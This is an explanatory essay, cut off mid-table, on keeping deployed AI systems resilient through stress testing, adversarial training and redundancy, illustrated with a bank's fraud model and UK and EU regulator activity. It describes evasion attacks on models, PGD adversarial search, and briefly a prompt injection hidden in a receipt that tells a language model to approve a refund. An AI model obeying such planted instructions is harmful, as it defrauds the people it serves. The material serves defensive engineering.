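# Stress Testing, Adversarial Training and Redundant Infrastructure for Keeping Deployed AI Systems Working

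## The shocks, the three methods and how resilience is measured

An AI system is resilient if it keeps working acceptably through a sudden change in its inputs, environment or supporting services, or recovers quickly afterwards. Engineers call such a change a shock. They prepare for shocks in three main ways: testing the system under severe simulated conditions (stress testing), training the model on inputs designed to defeat it (adversarial training), and keeping spare models, data feeds and hosting ready to take over (redundancy).

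The whole service has to survive the shock, and the model is only one part of it. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date repair procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician accepts it and takes the wrong action, yet no individual component appears to have failed.

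### One bank, four shocks

A bank might use a model to screen its customers' card payments for fraud. The model scores every payment, and the bank blocks those above a threshold or passes them to its investigators. The model draws on several data feeds: payment details from the card network, the customer's past spending, details of the phone or computer used, and a list of merchants with a history of fraud. It runs on computers the bank rents from an outside hosting provider.

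Adversarial inputs are inputs that someone chooses to make a model err. A thief with stolen card details might split one large purchase into several small ones, buy at the hours when the real customer usually shops, and adjust after each refusal until the payments go through. The bank's fraud detection service is still running normally and scores almost every other payment correctly, so its overall accuracy barely changes.

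A market dislocation is an abrupt break in prices, volumes or customer behaviour that makes past data a poor guide. Suppose a government closes the shops for a month. Customers who have always paid in person start buying everything online from merchants they have never used, and a bank's fraud model trained on last year's payments flags many of these purchases as likely card theft. Nobody is attacking the bank and its data feeds are accurate, but investigators now have thousands of honest customers to check, and real fraud can sit in their queue for days.

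In a partial data outage, some of the model's inputs go missing, arrive late or arrive corrupted while the rest still come through. Suppose the device feed stops. The software that assembles the inputs writes a zero for the missing device information, so the model receives a complete-looking row of numbers and returns a score in milliseconds. The scores are worse, but nothing on the operator's screen has changed. Engineers call this silent degradation. Criminals can also exploit it. Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) warn in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* that a financial system that does not check its input data may approve unauthorised transactions when an attacker feeds it corrupt records.

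A hosting outage is much easier to see. If the provider's data centre loses power, no scores arrive. The bank has to let payments through unscreened, refuse them, or use a fallback, which is a simpler way of providing the service, such as fixed rules or human review.

Of these four shocks, only the hosting outage stops the service. Under the other three it carries on answering.

### Where each method acts

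A stress test shows how a system behaves under a shock. The bank might replay a month of past payments with the device feed blanked out, or with online purchases tripled, and record how much fraud the model still catches. Random testing may rarely reach the dangerous conditions, so Pan and colleagues recommend concentrating tests on them. They list three ways to do this: running many more task cycles than usual, corrupting the input data, and imposing faults on the environment, such as a broken tool or a changed data format. The bank can also switch off one copy of the hosting and watch what the rest of the system does.

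The test leaves the model's parameters, the weak points in the feeds and the terms of the hosting contract unchanged. The benefit comes from what the bank does next, which could be retraining the model, buying a second feed, adding an alarm or deciding not to launch. Pan and colleagues treat retraining and policy changes of this kind as repairs, but note that evidence from the old configuration may no longer hold for the new one, so the bank has to test the affected parts again.

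Adversarial training changes the model. During training, the developers search a stated set of input alterations for the ones that most worsen the model's answers, then adjust its parameters so that it answers those altered inputs correctly. Tukur and colleagues describe a face-recognition lock whose developers train it on slightly manipulated images so that an intruder cannot fool it with the same trick. The bank could do something similar with disguised fraudulent payments. But the method does not change the feeds or the hosting, so the model would still catch no fraud if its server failed.

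Redundancy changes the system around the model. The bank keeps spare components that can do the same job, such as a second host, a second source of device data or perhaps a second model built differently. It also has a means of failover, which is the switch from a failed component to its spare. In Tukur and colleagues' example, an electricity grid has several AI controllers, and a secondary controller takes over at once if a cyberattack or hardware fault disables the primary. Redundancy doesn't make any model better at its task, so a spare that is a copy of the original will misclassify the same payments.

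The three methods fit fairly well into an older classification from computer engineering. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) divides the ways to make a system dependable into preventing, tolerating, removing and forecasting faults. Redundancy is fault tolerance, because service continues while the fault is present. Adversarial training tries to remove a weakness, or at least reduce it. Stress testing is mostly forecasting, because it estimates which faults exist and what they would do, but most fault removal also has to start with it.

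### Robustness and resilience

Robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when its inputs change. It is one part of resilience, though writers on AI often treat the two as the same. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance under a variety of circumstances and resilience as the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event. Its fuller definition of resilience also includes withstanding the event and, when necessary, degrading "safely and gracefully".

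*Fundamental Concepts of Cyber Resilience* (2018) distinguishes robustness from resilience by comparing how systems respond to a shock. If two equally good systems suffer the same shock, the more robust one performs better immediately afterwards. Resilience is measured from the low point, so the more resilient of two systems that have fallen equally far is the one that recovers more in a fixed period. The two properties are not independent, because a system with very little robustness will often fail beyond recovery.

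For the bank, one model might drop from catching 80% of fraud to catching 65% and stay there for a month. Another might drop to 30%, but set off an alarm, hand over to fixed rules within the hour and be back at 78% by evening. A laboratory test of the models alone would favour the first, but most banks would prefer the second service because it recovers the same day.

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) treats adversarial inputs as a matter for robustness up to a limit. Beyond that limit, the system around the model has to provide the mitigation. This is probably the best short argument for not relying on the model alone, but it does not settle where the limit lies or how much an organisation should spend on raising it.

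### Measuring resilience

The most familiar measure is availability, the share of time for which a service is ready to do its job. A service that was down for two hours in a 30-day month was available for 718 of 720 hours, or 99.7%. A service that needs several components at once can be no more available than the least available of them. Avižienis and colleagues define availability as readiness for *correct* service and an outage as any period of incorrect service, "including no service at all". But many monitoring tools check only whether the service replies, so they would count the bank's model as fully available while it scores payments with the device feed blank.

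Time to detect runs from the start of a failure until a person or an alarm notices it. Time to recover, as counted here, runs from detection until normal service returns. Pan and colleagues list both as measures of recoverability, which they keep separate from robustness. They add a check of whether an attempt to roll the system back to an earlier state succeeds.

Quality of output over time is the most informative measure and the hardest to collect. *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (2026) defines two levels of performance, an intended level and a minimum-required level. Operation is normal above the intended level, degraded between the two and interrupted below the minimum. A system is "survivable" if it can return to the intended level from degraded operation, and "recoverable" if it can do so from interrupted operation. The bank could set its intended level at 75% of fraud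 caught and its minimum at 40%.

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, quantified the same idea. They tested an AI agent that had learned to prevent overloads on a simulated electricity grid. They ran it with and without disturbances to its input data and plotted its reward (its running score) in both cases. The area between the two curves is the performance lost to the disturbance. They also measured how long the score kept falling and how long it took to recover. In one episode the fall lasted about 190 steps and the recovery about 110, or roughly 16 hours and 9 hours at five minutes a step.

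The disturbances came from three sources. The first blanked or distorted individual measurements at random, for half an hour at a time on average, much as faulty sensors would. The second altered every measurement at every step by up to 10% to make the agent's best action look worse. The third was an attacker that had learned when and where to interfere. The grid stayed up about 95% as long as it did undisturbed when the random faults were at their lowest setting, and less than 30% as long against the learned attacker.

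Their resilience figures also show how easily a single number can mislead. The learned attacker reduced survival by far the most, yet it caused the fewest separate dips in performance, 0.38 per thousand steps against 0.62 or more for everything else, perhaps because a grid that collapses early has little time to dip and recover. The lost area also did not grow steadily with the amount of random disturbance, and was larger at the 40% setting than at 100%. The averages cover 35 simulated runs of one agent on a small test grid, so some of this may be noise. Tjhay and colleagues leave to future work the score at which an agent would count as safe to operate.

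### Stopping and being wrong

An example shows why it matters whether the bank's model stops working or gives wrong answers. Suppose the bank handles 1.2 million payments a day, or 50,000 an hour. One payment in a thousand is fraudulent, or 50 an hour, and each fraud that gets through costs the bank £200. The model normally catches 80% of frauds.

In the first incident, the hosting fails for two hours and the bank lets all payments through unscreened. It misses 80 frauds it would otherwise have caught and loses £16,000. In the second, the device feed fails and the model keeps returning results, but it catches only 50% of fraud. Nobody notices for 95 hours, and the repair takes one more. Over those four days, the bank misses an extra 1,440 frauds and loses £288,000, eighteen times as much as in the first incident.

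| | Two-hour stop | Four days of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud caught during the incident | 0% | 50% |
| Extra loss per hour | £8,000 | £3,000 |
| Time to detect | 1 minute | 95 hours |
| Time to recover after detection | 1 hour 59 minutes | 1 hour |
| Total extra loss | £16,000 | £288,000 |
| Monthly availability, counting any reply | 99.7% | 100% |
| Monthly availability, counting only correct service | 99.7% | 86.7% |

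The stop is worse per hour than the wrong answers, but it costs less in total because everyone notices it at once. Under the wireless paper's thresholds of 75% and 40%, the stop counts as interrupted operation and the wrong answers as merely degraded, so a manager who ranked incidents by depth alone would rank the less costly one as worse. Money is better spent on faster detection than on faster repair, since halving the repair time in the second incident saves £1,500 and halving the detection time saves £142,500.

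The result depends on the assumptions. If the bank had found the faulty feed within about four hours and twenty minutes, and then taken the same hour to repair it, the wrong answers would have cost less than the stop. If the bank refuses all payments when it has no scores, the two-hour stop turns away 100,000 customer payments, nearly all of them honest. The stop then becomes the more expensive incident if each refusal costs more than about £2.90 in complaints and lost business. The comparison could also be different for a service that cannot safely pause at all, such as the control of a vehicle at speed.

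### What is in dispute

Few practitioners use only one method. Tukur and colleagues reviewed 60 studies and drew from them 34 guidelines, which include redundancy and failover, adversarial training, and red-teaming (hiring people to attack the system). *Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, also combines methods. It allows developers of high-risk systems to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, and requires them to take measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. These duties would probably not apply to the bank in the example, because *Annex III* of the Act, which lists the high-risk uses, includes credit scoring but exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

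The disagreement is over which method to rely on most against each shock when the budget is too small to do all three well. A bank worried about thieves could reasonably choose differently from one worried about outages at its hosting provider.

No study appears to have compared all three methods on one system under the same shocks. The review by Tukur and colleagues lists guidelines but does not measure them against one another. The grid experiment comes closer because it exposed a single agent to both missing data and deliberate attack, but Tjhay and colleagues did not then harden the agent or give it a backup. The case for each method therefore rests largely on evidence about that method alone. Studies often measure stress tests by the weaknesses they find, adversarial training by accuracy under attack, and redundancy by hours of uptime.

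## The case for stress testing

People who would spend on stress testing first usually start from the fact that a bank cannot repair a weakness it has not found. It also cannot sensibly insure against one, because it would not know which component to duplicate or how large a loss to expect. In the earlier example, a spare device feed and an alarm would have prevented most of the £288,000 loss, but the bank had no reason to buy either until it knew how badly the model performed without device data.

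Supporters of stress testing also argue that it covers more of the system than adversarial training, which can improve only the model. A stress test can check everything between the customer's card and the investigator's decision, including the data feeds, the software that assembles the inputs, the alarms and the staff. The tester also doesn't need to see inside the model. The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that a bank using an outside supplier's model may not receive the code, data or methods behind it. Such a bank probably cannot retrain the model, but it can send the model a million test payments and count the mistakes.

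### From bank capital to models

Stress testing became routine in banking after the financial crisis of 2008. *Systemic Risk in Finance*, a lecture by Hałaj, a stress-test specialist at the European Central Bank (ECB), begins the history with a US exercise in 2009. The tests measured whether banks had enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. The ECB and the Bank of England now each run a test every year.

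In a capital test, the supervisor writes a scenario for a few very bad years, with figures for unemployment, house prices and interest rates. In *Bank of England reveals Armageddon-style scenario for stress test*, Lyon (2026) describes one in which trade fractures, inflation soars and UK output plunges. Each bank works out what it would lose, and the supervisor compares the bank's remaining capital with a minimum. The results help determine how much capital the bank must hold.

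A liquidity test estimates the day a bank would run out of cash. It starts with the cash the bank has or could quickly raise, and subtracts the money that customers and lenders would take out each day. What the ECB calls the survival period ends on the first day the balance turns negative. The ECB also runs themed tests on subjects such as cyberattacks and climate, so the method is no longer limited to balance sheets.

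Supervision of banks' models developed separately and is looser. The main US guidance was SR 11-7, issued in April 2011, until the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with SR 26-2 in April 2026. They expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers conventional machine-learning models, such as fraud models, but not generative AI, which produces text or images, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. According to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance*, the agencies plan to ask for information on both generative and agentic AI.

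The agencies' examples of testing include trying a model on data its developers held back from training and on data from a different period. A stress test goes further by putting the model in conditions that may never have occurred. SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that ignores it faces no criticism for that alone.

### Testing a chosen scenario

In a scenario test, the testers choose a severe but plausible shock, translate it into inputs, run the service on those inputs, and compare the result with a limit they set beforehand.

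A stress test needs a specific shock. In *Bank Stress Testing*, Harrald (2025) bases his scenario for a modern bank run on customers trying to withdraw half of all deposits above the government guarantee within 48 hours. He checks the scenario against real failures such as Silicon Valley Bank's in 2023, when customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day. He also describes the morning of the imagined run hour by hour, including the 90-minute wait on the phone lines. If other lenders stop funding the bank too, his estimate rises to 60–80% of those deposits within 72 hours.

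Suppose the bank's fraud team chooses to test the month of closed shops. Its analysts take last month's payments, since they now know which were fraudulent, and rewrite the legitimate in-store purchases as online ones from merchants the customers have never used, leaving the frauds unchanged. Before running the test, they decide that the model must catch at least 75% of fraud and that no flagged payment may wait more than two days for an investigator. They set these limits in advance because a manager who has already seen a bad result will be tempted to call it tolerable.

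On a normal day the model flags 2,400 payments, including 960 of the day's 1,200 frauds, and the investigators can check 3,000. In the replay it flags 8,100 payments a day, including 900 frauds. That is 75% of the fraud, so the model just passes, but the queue grows by 5,100 payments a day. After about 28 hours the queue holds 6,000 payments, which is two days' work, and the service breaches its limit on the second day of a month-long shock.

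Those 28 hours are the fraud team's equivalent of a survival period. Testing only the model's catch rate would not have revealed the problem. The cheapest remedy may be to hire temporary staff or to review the largest payments first, neither of which requires changing the model.

### Searching for the breaking point

A reverse stress test runs the other way. The testers define a failure and search for the smallest shock that would cause it.

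For the bank, let *m* be the share of payments that arrive without device data and *s* the share of shop purchases that move online, each between 0 and 1. Suppose that a series of replays shows the catch rate, in per cent, to be roughly:

catch rate = 80 − 30*m* − 5*s* − 20*ms*

The last term accounts for the way the two shocks make each other worse. Without device data, the model relies on the customer's spending history, which is a poor guide once people stop going to shops. The bank's minimum catch rate is 40%, so the goal is to find the smallest *m* + *s* that pushes the rate below that.

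The catch rate falls to 50% if the whole device feed is lost and to 75% if every shop closes, so testing the two scenarios separately would show the service above its minimum both times. The search shows that the catch rate reaches the minimum when the feed is down and 40% of shop purchases have moved online, and anything worse is a breach. A heavy snowfall might move that many purchases online, without any government order.

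The smallest shock that causes a breach depends on how the bank measures the size of a shock. If it counts each percentage point of lost device data as three times as large as a point of displaced shopping, that shock is a 70% loss of device data with every shop closed. The search can't determine these weights, so the bank has to choose them by judging which events are likely.

Testers have no formula for how a real service responds to shocks, so they have to run a replay for each combination they try. Testing every combination of two shocks at 11 levels each takes 121 runs, and ten shocks would take almost 26 billion. Testers therefore use search algorithms that concentrate on combinations close to failure. Any breach these algorithms find is real for the service as tested, but they can miss breaches, so finding none does not rule them out.

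### Overloading the service

A load test changes how fast the work arrives. The bank scores about 14 payments a second on average, but suppose its busiest recent hour ran at 40. The testers replay that hour on a copy of the live service, at its real speed, then at double and triple speed, and record how long each score takes. They set the limit at two seconds per score, assuming the card network times out after that.

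Suppose the rented computers can score 100 payments a second. At 80 a second, double the peak, customers notice nothing. At 120, triple the peak, 20 more payments arrive each second than the service can score. After ten seconds, 200 are waiting and a new payment has to wait two seconds, which is the service's limit. Overload tends to be this abrupt, so good results at double the peak are a poor guide to results at triple.

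The testers then lower the load and time the recovery. A minute at 120 payments a second leaves 1,200 payments waiting, which should clear in 20 seconds once arrivals fall back to 40 a second. If clearing them takes ten minutes, shops' card terminals may be resending unanswered payments and keeping the service overloaded.

Testers also have to judge how far to push the load. In one of Harrald's scenarios, a stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold a fixed value, loses its peg and requests for wire transfers rise to five times their normal level. In another, a bank loses access to a payment network and millions of transactions pile up within hours. When the connection returns, the bank has to process the backlog on top of the day's ordinary payments, and the combined load could be far more than double its usual peak.

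### Breaking a component on purpose

In fault injection, the testers damage the service themselves. They begin with a prediction, such as "if the device feed stops, an alarm will sound within five minutes". Then they cut the feed for a small share of payments, keeping a switch ready to restore it, and watch whether the prediction holds.

The test can cost far less than the failure. Blank device data costs the bank £3,000 an hour in extra fraud when it affects all payments, so blanking the data for 1% of payments for one hour should cost about £30, plus staff time. If no alarm sounds, the bank has found the fault behind its £288,000 loss. If it then installs an alarm that sounds after five minutes, and the repair still takes an hour, the next failure of the feed would cost £3,250.

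Each kind of failure needs its own run, because an alarm that catches a missing feed may miss a feed that repeats yesterday's values. The testers also need a rule for stopping early, since a fault they inject into the live service can spread beyond the 1%.

Supporters of stress testing have a good argument against buying spare equipment first. A bank with a backup host does not know whether the switch to it works until someone turns off the main host.

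### What supervisors have tested

In January 2026 the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, to run AI-specific stress tests, as Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reported. The tests would prepare firms for market shocks set off by automated systems. The committee had received 84 written submissions, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026), and it accused the regulators of a "wait and see" approach.

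Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that charge in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She agreed that stress tests were valuable for understanding AI, but did not promise a separate one for AI. She said the Bank was analysing how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy, adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests, and developing simulations of AI trading agents to see when they would "herd", or all react in the same way and deepen a fall in prices.

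In its reply, the FCA cited its talks with industry and a "sandbox" where firms can experiment with AI, but no stress test, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, was partly satisfied with the Bank, saying it was "grasping the nettle to some extent" in Channel NewsAsia's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*.

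No test of the kind the committee wanted appears to have been completed by the end of November 2026. The closest is the Bank's 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test, which will include a scenario involving the most capable AI models, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test will examine how institutions respond to AI-related disruption and restore their services. The authorities planned a separate exercise for December on how they would coordinate during several such incidents at once. In October an industry group simulated disruption at a global cloud provider, which tested hosting more than AI.

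The plans for market shocks are vaguer. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) cites people familiar with the discussions who said AI was one option for the Bank's next system-wide exercise, but officials had made no decision. The current exercise, on private markets, already includes a fall in the value of AI companies.

Most of this work treats AI as a source of outside shocks to a bank, such as a better-equipped attacker or a crash in technology shares, which is a reasonable priority for a central bank. Business Quarter reports that 88% of firms responding to a survey by the Bank and the FCA expected the cyber abilities of advanced AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. But none of the exercises announced so far would clearly require a bank to run its own fraud model on altered inputs. The herding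 simulations come closest because they put AI agents themselves under stress, though a simulated trader may behave differently from one that a firm actually uses.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, has gone less far. Its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) warns that authorities may have to adapt their stress testing as AI advances, but proposes no particular test. It describes three hypothetical scenarios. In the first, criminals attack small banks until customers move their deposits to larger ones. In the second, a foreign state hides in large banks' systems and spies on them. In the third, another state attacks payment and settlement systems all at once, alongside a disinformation campaign.

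The ESRB does not assign probabilities to these scenarios or claim that they cover every case. The scenarios are also described without figures, so a bank that wanted to use them would have to supply its own. The spying scenario would be especially easy to test badly, because payments go through as usual while the intruders copy confidential data. A test that counted only interrupted payments would record no failure.

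### Chosen scenarios and false confidence

Critics object that a test covers only the scenarios its designers chose. Bank supervisors have met this problem. Hałaj describes analysts who tried to base a liquidity shock on past episodes in which deposits shrank for more than six months in a row. They found 19 since 2004 and removed the three worst as outliers. Even then, they saw signs that withdrawals could be more severe than in the "extreme" scenario of the ECB's 2019 liquidity test. The banks' survival periods also changed with the method used to design the shock. Whether the scenarios resemble later crises is a separate question.

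Reverse tests answer much of this objection. The bank in the example did not have to imagine a failed feed during a snowstorm, because the search started from a definition of failure and found that combination. But a search can vary only the quantities that the testers include. If nobody considers that the list of risky merchants could be wrong, a search over device data and shopping habits will not reveal that a corrupted list can cause a failure. Red-teaming may catch some of the failures that the search misses, because the attackers do not follow a script.

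Designers may also avoid scenarios they expect the model to fail, particularly if they built it. The US agencies' remedy is "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing in the bank to force a change. Effective challenge seems at least as important as the choice of search algorithm, since a developer who picks the scenarios can make almost any service pass.

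The worry about false confidence is harder to dismiss. According to the ESRB, the newest AI models can reportedly find unknown flaws even in systems previously thought fully secure and "exhaustively tested to the gold standard". Those systems had passed because earlier testers lacked the tools to break them. The ESRB also cites a simulated attack on a company network, built by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of the attack on average. By the middle of 2026, the latest models could complete every step on the same budget. Passing a test in 2025 was therefore weak evidence that a system could withstand attackers in 2026.

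The usual answer is to test repeatedly. A bank can treat a pass as temporary, rerun its tests whenever the model, a feed or the host changes, and turn each real incident into a permanent test. It can also report the breaking point instead of "passed", such as "falls below the minimum if the device feed fails and more than 40% of shop purchases move online", so that its board of directors knows what to worry about.

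Repeated testing takes time, and the ESRB explains why the delay can be dangerous. When a software company releases a security patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw it repairs, and the newest AI models can reportedly help them build a working attack in well under a day. A bank that spends a week testing the patch remains open to attack during that week, but installing it untested may bring down the bank's own service. As an example of the damage a faulty update can do, the ESRB cites the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024, when an update to security software crashed computers around the world. Losses were estimated at more than $5 billion for the largest US companies alone.

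Banks will probably need a quick set of automated tests for urgent patches and a slower, full search for breaking points. The quick tests would cover the failures that would cost the most and could run within an hour. The bank could then install the patch on a few machines before the rest. The full search can wait for a quieter week.

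## The case for adversarial training

A stress test may show the bank that disguised payments get past its fraud model, but the model will keep missing them until someone changes it. People who would prioritise spending on adversarial training want to make that change before an attack. If the model recognises a disguised payment, the bank does not have to notice a failure, or pay for a spare and switch to it.

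In the earlier example, a model that could still catch most fraud without device data would have kept the loss small, even though nobody noticed the failed feed for 95 hours. Speed matters more when the shock is an attack, because a purchase on a stolen card takes seconds and an alarm five minutes later is too late to prevent the £200 loss.

Hardening is also part of the model itself, so if the bank installs the hardened model on its backup host, the backup has the same protection. Scoring a payment takes no longer than before, unless the hardened model has to be larger.

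### The worst case as a training goal

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an answer, until its average error on past examples is small. Adversarial training replaces the error on each example with the worst error an attacker could cause by altering it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its usual mathematical form:

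minimise over *θ*: E [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

*x* is an input, such as the row of numbers that describes a payment, and *y* is the right answer. *θ* is the model's parameters, and *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. *δ* is an alteration to the input, and *S* is the set of alterations the attacker may use. E is the average over all examples. The attacker picks the most damaging alteration to each payment inside the brackets, while the developers look for the parameters that minimize the average of those worst losses outside them.

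The idea of preparing for the worst case is much older than the 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues, who trace it to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s. Other researchers had already trained neural networks on altered inputs. The paper added a stronger search for the worst alteration and evidence that developers could solve the whole problem in practice.

The formula also shows why adversarial training is more appealing than testing alone. If the worst loss over *S* is small enough, no alteration in *S* can make the model fail on those examples, even one nobody has thought of. But this holds only if the search finds the worst alteration.

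### Searching for the worst input

The usual search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at a random point within the allowed distance of the original input. It calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each number of the input would affect the loss, then moves every number one small step in the direction that raises the loss. If a number passes its limit, PGD moves it back to the limit, which is the "projection". It then repeats these steps from the new point.

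In one experiment, Mądry and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They let the attacker change each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, by up to 8, and PGD took seven steps of size 2. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves the full distance in one step, which is quicker but can miss the worst point if the loss curves along the way.

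The outer update is simpler. The developers make an ordinary training adjustment using the altered photograph and its original label, then repeat the search on the next batch, because the worst alterations change as the model does. Danskin's theorem implies that this adjustment lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for neural networks, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments, in which the loss on altered examples kept falling during training.

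They also checked whether PGD was missing worse alterations by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered closely, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do little better, but it does not rule out a rare, isolated point where the model fails badly.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an ordinary network was right 99.2% of the time on unaltered images but only 6.4% of the time under FGSM. The hardened network scored 98.8% on unaltered images and at least 89.3% against every attack in the main tests. On CIFAR-10, the hardened network got only 45.8% right under the strongest PGD attack. It got 64.2% right when the attacker had to build the alterations on a separately trained copy, which is closer to the position of a thief who cannot see inside the bank's model.

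Results have improved since. Under the same limit of 8 per colour value, the most robust CIFAR-10 model surveyed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) correctly classifies 75.28% of images under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, but still misclassifies about one in four.

Adversarial training also seems to repair models better than retraining guided by ordinary software-testing measures. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023) compared it with methods that choose retraining inputs by measures such as neuron coverage, roughly the share of a network's units that the inputs activate. Adversarial training always gave the largest improvement. One model repaired with neuron coverage scored 67.9% against FGSM, a weak attack, but only 23.8% against the stronger AutoAttack, so anyone who tested the repair only with FGSM would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

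### A model with two features

A fraud model with two features can illustrate the aim of adversarial training. Suppose the first feature measures how unfamiliar the customer's device is and the second measures how unusual the payment amount is. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, and the bank blocks any payment that scores above zero.

The current weights are (2, −1). The negative weight might have come from a year when thieves mostly made small purchases. A fraudulent payment with features (1, 1) scores 2 − 1 = 1, so the bank blocks it.

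Suppose the thief can change each feature by up to *ε*. The thief does the most damage by lowering the first feature and raising the second, which reduces the score by *ε* times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or 3*ε*. The payment gets through once *ε* exceeds one third. A model with weights (0.6, 0.6) starts with a score of 1.2 and loses only 1.2*ε*.

| What happens to the payment | Score with weights (2, −1) | Score with weights (0.6, 0.6) |
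|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1.2 |
| Worst change of up to 0.2 per feature | 0.4 | 0.96 |
| Worst change of up to 0.4 per feature | −0.2 | 0.72 |
| First feature lost and replaced by zero | −1 | 0.6 |

The second model survives all three shocks because it does not lean so heavily on one feature.

A single training step only partly fixes the first model. With *ε* at 0.4, the worst version of the payment is (0.6, 1.4), which scores −0.2. One update on that version, using the logistic loss (a common loss function) and a step size of 1, changes the weights to about (2.33, −0.23). The payment's worst score under changes of up to 0.4 is now 1.08, so that attack fails. But if the device feature disappears, the score is −0.23 and the fraud still gets through. A second update, on a copy of the payment with the device feature set to zero, changes the weights to about (2.33, 0.33) and fixes that as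 well.

The example shows what adversarial training aims for but does not prove that the training achieves it. It has only one payment and two features, so the worst change is easy to calculate exactly. A real model has to fit millions of payments, many of them honest and some of them pulling the weights in opposite directions, and the search for the worst change is only approximate.

### The choice of allowed changes

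The two updates had different effects because they used different sets *S*. The developers have to choose *S*, and their choice determines which shock the training covers.

*S* should contain the small adjustments a thief can actually make. He can choose the amount and hour of a purchase fairly freely, but he cannot easily rewrite two years of the customer's spending history. If *S* is too small, it leaves out real attacks, and protection can end abruptly at its edge. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network on changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy fell sharply just beyond that. If *S* is too large, it includes changes that destroy the evidence the model needs. Mądry and colleagues also point out that an attacker who can move every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square. Even if *S* is well chosen, the thief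 can still try something outside it.

To prepare for a market dislocation, the developers change the mix of payments but not the individual payments. The inner search then looks for the worst mix within a range, such as from normal shopping to every shop being closed. In the earlier stress test, the bank's model caught 80% of fraud in normal conditions and 75% with every shop closed. Suppose another model caught 78% in both conditions. Ordinary training would select the first model, while training for the worst mix would select the second. However, a real dislocation may fall outside any range the bank considered.

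For lost data, *S* contains deletions. The bank's model has four feeds, so if at most one fails at a time, there are five versions of each payment, including the intact one. Allowing any combination of failures gives sixteen. The developers can try every version and train on the one with the largest loss, so they don't need a gradient to find the worst case and cannot miss it. But training cannot restore information that only the missing feed carried.

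Many banks' fraud models are collections of decision trees. Exhaustive searches of this kind work on them too, but PGD does not because the trees have no useful gradient, so developers need another way to search for small changes.

### Adapting the method to text

The bank might also use a language model to read customers' messages about disputed payments. The allowed set is much harder to define here, because a sentence cannot be changed by a numerical amount such as 0.2. The number of changed words is a poor measure of how far apart two messages are, because removing "not" from "I did not make this payment" reverses its meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it.

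Developers instead define the set with rules and examples. It might include paraphrases and formatting changes, which Pan and colleagues recommend for testing such systems. It might also include added text, such as a hidden line in an attached receipt that instructs the model to approve the refund. Someone has to check that each paraphrased message still deserves the same answer, or the training will teach the model mistakes.

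The search is also harder, because a 20-word message with five possible substitutes for each word has more than 3,600 trillion versions. One approach is to try a few substitutions at a time and keep those that worsen the answer most, using gradients to guide the choice of words. Another is to have people or other language models write attacks and add the successful ones to the training data. Both approaches produce messages that a real attacker could send, but they are slow and depend on the attackers' skill.

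Developers can also search inside the model, where each word is represented by a long list of numbers. Those numbers can change by small amounts, so PGD works again and the search is much faster. But the altered numbers usually match no real word, so a model may learn to resist inputs that nobody could type. This does not guarantee that it will resist a cleverly worded message.

There is also no single right answer to a customer's message, so the loss has to measure something narrower, such as how likely the model is to obey the hidden instruction. Developers usually mix ordinary requests into the training, because a model that refused everything would resist every attack but be useless to honest customers.

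### The cost in accuracy

Hardened models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. The two-feature model shows why. Suppose an honest customer buys an expensive sofa on her usual phone, which gives features (0, 1). The old weights score her payment at −1 and let it through, but the new weights score it at 0.6 and block it. Her payment has the same features as the fraudulent payment with its device data missing, so no choice of weights can classify both correctly.

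Bunzel measured how much accuracy 186 hardened image models, published between 2018 and 2024, lost on unaltered images by comparing each with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. CIFAR-100 is a harder version of CIFAR-10, with 100 classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection with 1,000 classes.

| Images and allowed change | Average accuracy, unaltered | Average accuracy under attack | Average accuracy lost against an ordinary model |
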